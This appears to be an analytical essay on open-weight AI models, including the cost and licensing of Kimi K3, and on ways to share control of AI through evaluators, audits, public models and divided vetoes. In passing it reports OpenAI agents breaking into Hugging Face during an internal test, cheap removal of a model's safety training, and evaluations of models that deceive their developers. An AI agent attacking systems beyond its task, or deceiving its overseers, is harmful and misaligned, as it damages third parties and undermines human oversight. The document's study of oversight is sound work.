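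Many models that companies call open don't meet this definition. Meta published the weights of Llama 2, but its licence required the very largest companies to ask permission, and the Open Source Initiative doesn't recognise the model as open source. Smith and colleagues describe "open-washing", in which a company advertises a system as open while withholding parts that others need to examine or rebuild it. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has published powerful models in full, but they get less attention and use than large companies' models.

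In 2025 Solaiman and six colleagues argued that publishing part of an AI system doesn't ensure that anyone can use it. People also need computing power and other resources, tools they have the skill to operate, and a model that suits their purpose, which may mean one that works in their language. The researchers compared two open-weight models with two closed ones and found that similar practical considerations applied to all four.

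### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 makes the need for resources easy to calculate. Moonshot says that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and stores them in a 4-bit format. A byte is 8 bits, so the weights need at least this much memory:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Developers run such models on accelerators, chips designed for this kind of calculation. A common type has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1,400 gigabytes of weights need at least 18 of them. According to Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and policy, the actual download is 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to 20. The extra space is probably for scaling factors stored alongside the 4-bit numbers and for parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision.

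Even 20 accelerators would leave Kimi K3 almost no room for the text it is processing. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that the model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token. This greatly reduces the computation, but the other parameters must stay readily available because the next token may need them.

At an assumed price of $25,000 each, 64 accelerators would cost a hospital $1.6 million before networking, electricity and staff. Renting them at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $92,000 a month. A hospital that only wants clearer letters would not pay anything like this.

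Many open models are much smaller. OpenAI published two in August 2025, and the larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, according to Fortune (2025). A hospital could afford such a chip, and the model may well be good enough for the letters, although it is far less capable than K3.

### How rival hosts help

The hospital can avoid buying accelerators by paying a company that already has them. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. If the hospital sends 40 million tokens of notes a month and gets back 10 million tokens of letters, it pays $270. The same amount of text would cost $900 at Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.1.

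This is also hosted access, but any company that can obtain the weights and run them can offer the same model. The hospital can therefore leave a host that raises its price or handles records carelessly, and its letters needn't change. Competition also gives hosts a reason to keep prices low. Nvidia, which makes most of the accelerators used for AI, offers K3 on a trial service. According to the Hindustan Times article *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American hosts, which keeps its data separate.

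K3's licence makes this kind of competition harder. The hospital can use the model internally for free, but a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 asked large businesses only to display the model's name, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes.

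Moonshot has understandable reasons for the change. It spent heavily on training K3 and wants some of the income that other hosts earn from it. It needs those hosts because it had too few computers to serve everyone who wanted the model, so it paused new sign-ups after the launch. In August, Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that Moonshot was negotiating with all three companies. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* reported that it wanted up to 30% of what they earned from the model.

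These agreements also give governments something to regulate. Interconnected points out that American officials may have no legal power to stop a company from downloading a public file, but could more easily block a contract with a Chinese firm. If they put Moonshot on a sanctions list, the hospital's host might have to drop K3 within days. The hospital would still have the right to run the model itself, but that right is of limited use without 64 accelerators.

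A host can also add its own conditions. Databricks, an American data company, forbids customers to use the Kimi models it hosts, or their output, to build competing AI, and its terms describe the models as proprietary.

### Why publishing a model may not spread power

In a 2024 *Nature* article, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against expecting openness to spread power. They accept that open models can be easier to examine, reuse and extend. But they argue that the resources needed to build AI and profit from it remain concentrated, whether or not a company publishes its models' weights.

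Computing power is the clearest example. The hospital could have every layer of the system and still have too few accelerators to rebuild it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. If each performed 400 trillion calculations a second without a break, the 64 accelerators that can run K3 would need about 25 years for a training run of that size.

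Good data and labour are also expensive. Developers need engineers, as well as large numbers of people who write and rate example answers, often for low pay. Even a group that trains a good model may struggle to reach customers, who tend to buy what their cloud company or office software already offers.

Companies can also benefit from what they give away. Meta created PyTorch, a free set of tools that most AI researchers use. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that Meta benefits when outside developers use the same tools as its own staff. Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation in 2022 and no longer controls it alone, but the company still gains because many outside developers are used to working with PyTorch.

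In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Sam Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on home computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026, from the court case between Elon Musk and Altman). An open release can protect an established company by removing the market for a newcomer's first product.

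Widder and colleagues are right that publishing a model doesn't make its users equal. Suppose a large company has 64,000 accelerators and a university has 64. Both have K3, but the company can run a thousand times as many copies. It can also use them to improve a model that it doesn't publish.

### What defenders of open models reply

Defenders of open models can answer that Widder and colleagues set too high a standard. The hospital's alternative to an open model is usually a hosted one, and an open model can reduce the provider's power over the hospital without making the two equal. The hospital still depends on somebody for chips or hosting, but it no longer needs one company's permission to keep using a model that works.

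*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Nvidia and 24 other signatories, argues that open weights let startups and public institutions build on an advanced model without training one. It says they also create competition in chips, hosting and applications, and let customers keep what they have built. The letter recommends cheap, specialised models for everyday tasks and the best models only for the hardest. This is a good way to deal with the cost of K3, since the hospital doesn't need one of the world's largest models to explain a prescription.

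An incident in July supports their point about independence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, but the models' security rules blocked the requests. It ran open models on its own computers instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A victim with only hosted access might have had to ask an AI company for an exception during the attack, possibly OpenAI, which had built the attacking agents.

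Open weights can also spread the ability to build models. Moonshot was founded in 2023 and has less computing power than the leading American companies, yet its model, K3, competes with theirs. But TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that the American government has accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property. The dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. If the accusation is true, K3 is weaker evidence that a company can come close to the frontier on its own.

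### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A year earlier, its estimates for individual tests had ranged from 5 to 22 months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that distillation could bring Chinese models, many of which are open, to within a few months of American ones. In his November estimate, he allowed for a lead of up to a year, so the lag is probably between three months and a year, depending on the task and on who makes the estimate.

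K3's results suggest that the gap was small in July. Moonshot lists nine coding tests. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on seven, Claude Fable 5 on three, and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 on all nine. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only seven weeks before Moonshot published K3's weights.

The comparison probably makes K3 look stronger than it is. Moonshot chose the tests, one of which was its own, and ran many of them itself. Fable 5 also passed some requests to a weaker model for safety reasons, including on 35% of the tasks in one test. Moonshot says K3 trails Fable 5 and Sol overall and has a "noticeable gap in user experience". The comparison also covered only models the public could use. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so its selected partners had a model of Fable 5's class almost four months before anyone could download K3.

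How far open models lag behind closed ones affects how much a closed provider can demand from its customers. Suppose a closed model saves a hospital £1 million a year before fees, and an open one saves it £850,000 after hosting costs. If the closed provider charges more than £150,000, the hospital would do better to switch. If the open model were further behind and saved only £400,000, the provider could charge up to £600,000. The hospital benefits from the open model even if it never uses it, because the provider knows that it could. Rival closed models also limit what the provider can charge, but their owners can withdraw them.

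An open model that is six months behind is less help against an opponent with a better one. Last winter's model may be good enough to write the hospital's letters, but it would be less useful for protecting the hospital's records from criminals using a newer model to break in. The lag would also matter more if AI sped up its own development.

### Who decides whether the next model is open

Publishing one model doesn't commit a developer to publishing the next. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company switched to open weights, according to Interconnected. Alibaba, another leading Chinese developer, has offered the most advanced version of its Qwen model only through its own cloud. If Moonshot decided that openness no longer helped its business, users could keep K3, but it would fall further behind newer models each month.

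Governments can also affect the supply. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed licences for exporting the core technology of advanced models, including weights and source code. According to ChinaTalk, one of the draft's thresholds is 2 trillion parameters, which only four Chinese models since mid-2024 exceed, including K3. The proposal exempts material that is already public, so companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source AI exports could get simpler treatment, such as automatic licences. The draft therefore needn't end Chinese open releases, but officials in Beijing would have a say in whether hospitals elsewhere get K3's successor.

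### The dispute of July 2026

OpenAI presented the two open models it published in 2025 as a way to spread power. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) said the release would help make AI available to many people and "not concentrated in the hands of the few". But OpenAI kept the training data and methods of its best models secret.

By July 2026, American officials were debating what to do about Chinese open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights. OpenAI's position was milder than the headline suggests. A spokesperson called open source part of "democratizing access", within a national framework that the company hadn't specified, and said China's progress was not an argument against openness.

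The open letter appeared on Friday 24 July, with Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral among the first 25 signatories. It asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and not to treat all distillation as theft. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. OpenAI thus changed its public emphasis within days, although it had never called for a ban and had published open weights itself.

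Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and agreed that open weights expand access and give customers more control. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as measures to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation.

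Money helps explain these positions. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their income from models that only they control. But OpenAI signed a letter that seemed to go against its business interests, and Amodei pointed out that the ban he rejected would have protected his company from competition. In any case, whether open weights are safe doesn't depend on the companies' motives.

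### Weights that nobody can recall

If a hosted model turns out to help people make weapons, its provider can block the requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can do none of these things. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the dangerous one can keep it. The letter's signatories concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

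People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and the model kept its general abilities. They used further training, as Perplexity did to get DeepSeek's model to discuss Tiananmen Square. No developer has found a reliable way to allow changes like Perplexity's while preventing the removal of safeguards.

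The signatories reply that closed models aren't safe either, because people can break into them, misuse them or miss their faults. They also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Other researchers recommend assessing marginal risk, the harm that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. This is the right comparison, and for most models the added harm is probably small. Chinese spies, for example, managed to use Anthropic's hosted models. But Anthropic could study what they did and close their accounts, which Moonshot couldn't do if the spies ran K3 on their own machines.

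Amodei doubts that broad access always helps defenders more than attackers. His best example is biology, because someone might turn a virus into a weapon much faster than others could develop and deliver a defence. In software, defenders get part of their head start because open models lag behind closed ones. A shorter lag would give the hospital a better alternative to its provider, but it would also leave the hospital's software suppliers less time to fix their products.

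Developers can reduce the risk before they publish a model. OpenAI trained a version of its 2025 open model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and released the model after finding that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. The same year, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model resisted extensive later training on the subject, though it could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Such methods are promising, but developers have to get them right before release because they cannot recall a published model.

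The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed the effects of openness in a 2017 paper in *Global Policy*. He thought it could make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. But it could also make the race to build very advanced AI closer, because a leader whose rivals can copy its work has less time to spend on safety. It seemed desirable to him for a developer to let outsiders contribute to its safety work and examine its plans and goals, but he was less sure about the effects of sharing the technology itself.

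Bostrom wrote before there were useful chatbots to copy, and the events of 2026 fit both halves of his argument. K3 gave customers an alternative to a few American companies, and competition from China is one of the reasons Amodei gives for not stopping development altogether. Under Bostrom's distinction, a company could also keep a dangerous model's weights private while letting outsiders examine its tests, its plans and how it uses the model internally, a combination that neither side emphasised in July. That would do little for a hospital that wants to keep an old model, though the old model is unlikely to be the dangerous one.

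Governments can do little about a file that people have already copied. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Safety tests also do the most good before a model is published. On 4 August the White House gave AI companies a voluntary testing framework that left out American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The framework covered closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and open models might have to be tested later if they became much more capable. This makes some sense while the best closed models are stronger, but if officials wait until an open model proves dangerous, its weights will already be public.

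## Sharing control of AI as well as its use

Nobody can take back a published model, so whoever decides to publish one decides for everyone it may affect. In August 2022, the London company Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions and can run on a gaming computer. Artists and programmers could use, change and build on it, but other people could use it to make fake, damaging pictures of real people.

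Stability AI's motto was "AI by the people, for the people", and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, argued that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam except the Vietnamese. That is a good reason to let Vietnamese developers adapt the company's image model, Stable Diffusion. But as *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* points out, a single company had decided that everyone should have a technology with both good and harmful uses. It isn't clear that this made the governance of AI more democratic.

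### Four meanings of democratising AI

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people use the phrase for four different goals:

- Sharing use: more people can use AI systems.
- Sharing development: more people can help design and build them.
- Sharing profits: the money that AI companies make reaches more people.
- Sharing governance: more people influence decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared.

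Many people could use and develop Stable Diffusion, but few had a say in its governance. A drug-discovery model could instead have few users while many people share its benefits and have a say in its control. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would benefit from using such a model, and somebody could repurpose it to find poisons. Voters' representatives could license a few laboratories to use it and require them to make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

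Seger and colleagues give sharing the governance of AI priority over sharing its use, development or profits, because sharing those is good only if it suits the interests and values of the people it affects. They prefer the term "broad accessibility" when people just mean that everyone can get a system.

Their argument works only if someone can carry out the public's decision. Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that helps image models copy a style, because they feared people would use it to mislead others. Within 11 days, someone reproduced the technique for Stable Diffusion, and later published their version. A public vote to withhold the code would not have prevented this either.

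Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would make a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever passed a threshold such as 1% of the world's output, which is currently more than $1 trillion a year. Like a token tax, the donations could do a great deal of good without giving the people who benefited any more say over the companies' models.

Some philosophers doubt that more participation is the right goal. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, gives five reasons to oppose broad, direct participation in AI governance. He thinks it answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses so many resources that it causes injustice, creates moral problems of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. Suppose every school in a country uses the same AI tutor, and campaigners want parents,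 teachers and pupils to vote on how it teaches history and marks essays. The country already has an education ministry, and parents who work night shifts would have less time for meetings than other parents.

Himmelreich still wants to make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic, so he might start with the ministry. Seger and colleagues would count that as sharing governance, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) also reply to the sceptics in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, which lists eight common arguments they consider plausible but mistaken. Himmelreich's point about resources is a good reason not to vote on every product feature. His point about duplication is weaker where no public body supervises a decision, such as how a company uses a model it hasn't released.

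### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside an AI company can learn things that only its staff would otherwise know. The company still decides what to do, but it has less control over what outsiders can find out.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outsiders need this access because testing a finished model reveals too little. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause serious harm inside a company long before release. Testing a released model couldn't have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during an internal test. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.

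On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others published their terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, evaluators would control what they write and tell the public what access they had. They would not do other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on their findings.

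Anthropic's first choice of evaluator doesn't seem to meet the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the company chose the consulting firm Accenture, its existing partner in a joint business group, and will pay for the work directly. The history of accounting shows why such ties matter. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Accenture's specialists may well do an honest job, but their firm could lose business if they upset Anthropic.

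The companies and evaluators also disagreed about who would control the reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cited two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, partly because they feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but didn't seek approval over whole reports.

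On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

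Apollo's terms give it limited independence. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property, but not because the information is embarrassing. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team turned off a monitoring system, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

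Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is right, because employees don't need the company to choose whom they can talk to.

Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but said they had drafted and redacted their report partly with the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in mind. Employees also have reason to be careful. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

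Even a completely independent evaluator can't make a company act on a finding. If Apollo Research reports that an OpenAI training run rewards deception, for example, OpenAI can still continue the run. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on companies' decisions.

### Audits that the law requires

A law can require a company to let others check its models and can give a public authority the power to order changes. By late 2026, companies were subject to some laws and had made some promises of their own.

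| Measure | Date | Binding force |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with EU enforcement from August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Fines |
| American framework for reviewing new models | Completed on 1 August 2026 | Voluntary |
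| Embedded evaluators | Promised on 12 September 2026 | Contracts between companies and evaluators |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026 | None in law |

The EU's powers are the strongest of these. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. These powers move control from companies to the Commission, but ordinary Europeans gain influence only indirectly. The EU also relies on technical standards, voluntary codes and "sandboxes", in which companies try out systems under official supervision. *From technology to democracy* questions whether these expert-driven tools leave enough room for public participation and accountability.

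American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's law makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require an outside audit. In June, OpenAI (2026) backed California's law, New York's law and a similar bill in Illinois. It also asked Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models, which would go further than disclosure. But it wanted the federal rules to override state laws on the same risks, so the states would lose a power that several had only recently begun to use.

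The one-page White House accord includes independent evaluation among its four measures but, Reuters notes, doesn't explain how to carry it out. Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding". It seems to have had some effect, because ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord.

Few people have read the American framework for reviewing AI models before their release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed the framework to selected technology companies in August but left out most smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Small developers can't prepare for a review under a framework they haven't seen, and voters can't tell whether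 officials treat every company alike. The framework therefore gives officials some influence over companies and big companies an advantage over small ones, but it gives the public no control.

Legal audits can also fail because the audited companies pay for them. A law could avoid this by charging every large developer a fee and letting a regulator assign the auditors. An auditor could then publish bad news without losing a client, though she might still hope for a job at the company later.

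### Moving data and agents to another provider

Laws on portability and interoperability are meant to move power from providers to their customers. Portability lets a school take its data and settings to a different AI tutor, and interoperability lets the new tutor work with the school's other software.

Suppose a rival tutor is just as good, and a school that switches to it would stay for three years. If switching costs £30,000 in lost records and staff time, the current provider can charge £10,000 a year more than the rival before the school would save money by leaving. If the provider had to hand over pupils' records in a format the rival could read, switching might cost £6,000, and the provider could then charge only £2,000 a year more.

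Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that such dependence is already widespread. It cites MIT and Georgia Tech research finding that closed models get about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, even though open ones are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. When OpenAI changed how software connects to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced expensive updates. Brookings wants data portability, interoperability and non-discriminatory access, so that companies can't use their control of data, computing power and models to shut out competitors. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, so a new developer may have to rent computing power from a rival.

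A school, like the baker who applies to another lender, gains little by moving if the next tutor makes the same mistakes. It also wouldn't have a vote at either company. An agent that works well with one model may work badly with another, even if all the data transfers perfectly. A thief who gets into an account could export years of private information in a few minutes, so providers need to check carefully who is requesting an export.

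### Publicly owned models and computers

A government could pay for a public AI tutor to give schools an alternative to commercial ones. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that is critical of large technology companies, recommends public computing power, open datasets and more university research. It also wants governments to attach conditions to public money, such as open licences and public oversight. These measures would move the power to build AI from a few companies to universities, charities and small firms, but much of that power would stay with whoever decides which projects get computer time.

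The language model BLOOM is an early example. The company Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteers, who spent a year building it with funding from the French government. BLOOM worked in 46 languages, many more than a company interested mainly in American customers would have needed. But ChatGPT appeared within five months of BLOOM's release in 2022 and was much easier for ordinary people to use. If a public model falls behind commercial ones, few people will choose it as an alternative.

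A public AI tutor could also fail because so many schools relied on it. If every school did, a minister who could change its instructions might alter what a whole generation learned about the government.

Public broadcasting has had this problem for decades. In Poland, a law passed around the start of 2016 let the treasury minister appoint the heads of public television, which soon favoured the ruling party. In Germany, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and officials could hold at most a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national public broadcaster. Both broadcasters belonged to the public, but the German rules made it much harder for a government to control what people watched.

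### Public input into a model's rules

Companies can ask the public what a model should refuse, how it should handle political questions and whose values it should follow. This would move some power from the staff who write the rules to the people those rules affect, if companies have to act on the answers.

Open online consultations mostly attract people who already care about the subject. Seger and colleagues prefer representative deliberation, in which organisers choose people by lottery so that the group resembles the whole population. Members hear from experts and people with a stake in the decision, discuss the question and make recommendations. Meta has used this method in several countries, and later at a nearly global scale.

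In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the rules they favoured. Only about half of the ideas in those rules overlapped with Anthropic's own rules, but Anthropic didn't have to use the public's rules in its products.

Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the facade* criticises companies for setting up advisory councils while keeping the right to ignore them. A company can choose a harmless question, publish the answer and look democratic without giving up anything. A stricter arrangement would require it to adopt the recommendations or explain its refusal to a regulator who could overrule it. Even then, a majority could choose rules that are unfair to a minority. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) proposes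 that the rules governing AI systems give the public ways to contest those systems. A pupil whom an AI tutor consistently marked down for writing in dialect would benefit more from a right to challenge her marks than from one vote among millions on the tutor's rules.

### Preventing one person from directing a system alone

A company or ministry can require two people to approve any change to a model's instructions, and keep a record that neither can delete. This moves power from the most senior person to colleagues who can refuse a change. The two-person rule could have stopped the unauthorised change that made Grok talk about South Africa if, as xAI said, one employee acted alone.

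Requiring a second person to approve changes to a model does little if the person proposing the change can dismiss the approver. A chief executive who wants a model to favour his opinions can usually find somebody to approve the change. The approver therefore needs a secure job and a duty to someone else, such as a regulator or an independent board.

A board may not be enough to check the chief executive of an AI company. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't run the company without its staff. The employees' leverage protected the chief executive in this case, but it might restrain him in another dispute, unless AI had already replaced most of them.

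### Would governments get too much power?

Most of these proposals give more responsibility to governments, which already have police, courts and armies. Several AI companies compete for customers, but a country has only one national government. A government that could read every developer's secrets, stop any release and run the schools' tutor might be more dangerous than any company. In 2026, the Trump administration chose who could use new models, so this worry has some basis.

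Leaving control with companies wouldn't keep the government out. The administration gained influence over them without a new law from Congress, and it hadn't published its framework for reviewing models. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would give the government a formal power but also limit what it could do informally.

People can share control of AI without trusting the government if they divide that control among bodies that can block one another. Suppose an official wants to make an AI tutor praise the ruling party, and a ministry, an independent regulator and a court each have a 20% chance of allowing it. If they decide independently and all three must agree, the change has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, chance of going through. If the same party controls all three, the chance may still be 20% or more.

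Such vetoes can also block useful changes. If each of the three bodies has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing one, only about 73% get through. Vetoes can be dangerous when somebody needs to act quickly. If all three bodies had to agree before anyone could stop an AI tutor that was giving children harmful advice, one slow or captured body could keep it running. It is safer to let any one of them suspend a system for a short time, and to require wider agreement before anyone gives the system new political instructions.

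The United States already has some of this division. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, less than two months after the federal government accepted a voluntary accord. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from risky ones. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they said ChatGPT had done to its users. Bonta relied on general laws about public nuisance and unfair competition, which California had long before it regulated AI.

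According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. That could be a fair complaint, since Attorney General Bonta is an elected politician and can choose whom to sue. But to punish OpenAI, he has to persuade a court, where OpenAI can see his evidence and answer it.

Governments and companies can also work together, which leaves much less to stop either of them. A government might protect a few companies from competition in return for models that suit it. Federal rules that overrode state rules would make this easier, because fewer bodies could object. Evaluators who can publish without either side's permission would make such a bargain harder to hide.

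Each body's powers also matter. A food inspector can close a dirty restaurant but can't choose the menu. Similarly, a regulator could be allowed to suspend a dangerous model but not to use it for its own purposes or tell it what to say. If the suspension ended after 30 days unless a court extended it, the regulator would have to explain the danger to somebody it didn't control.
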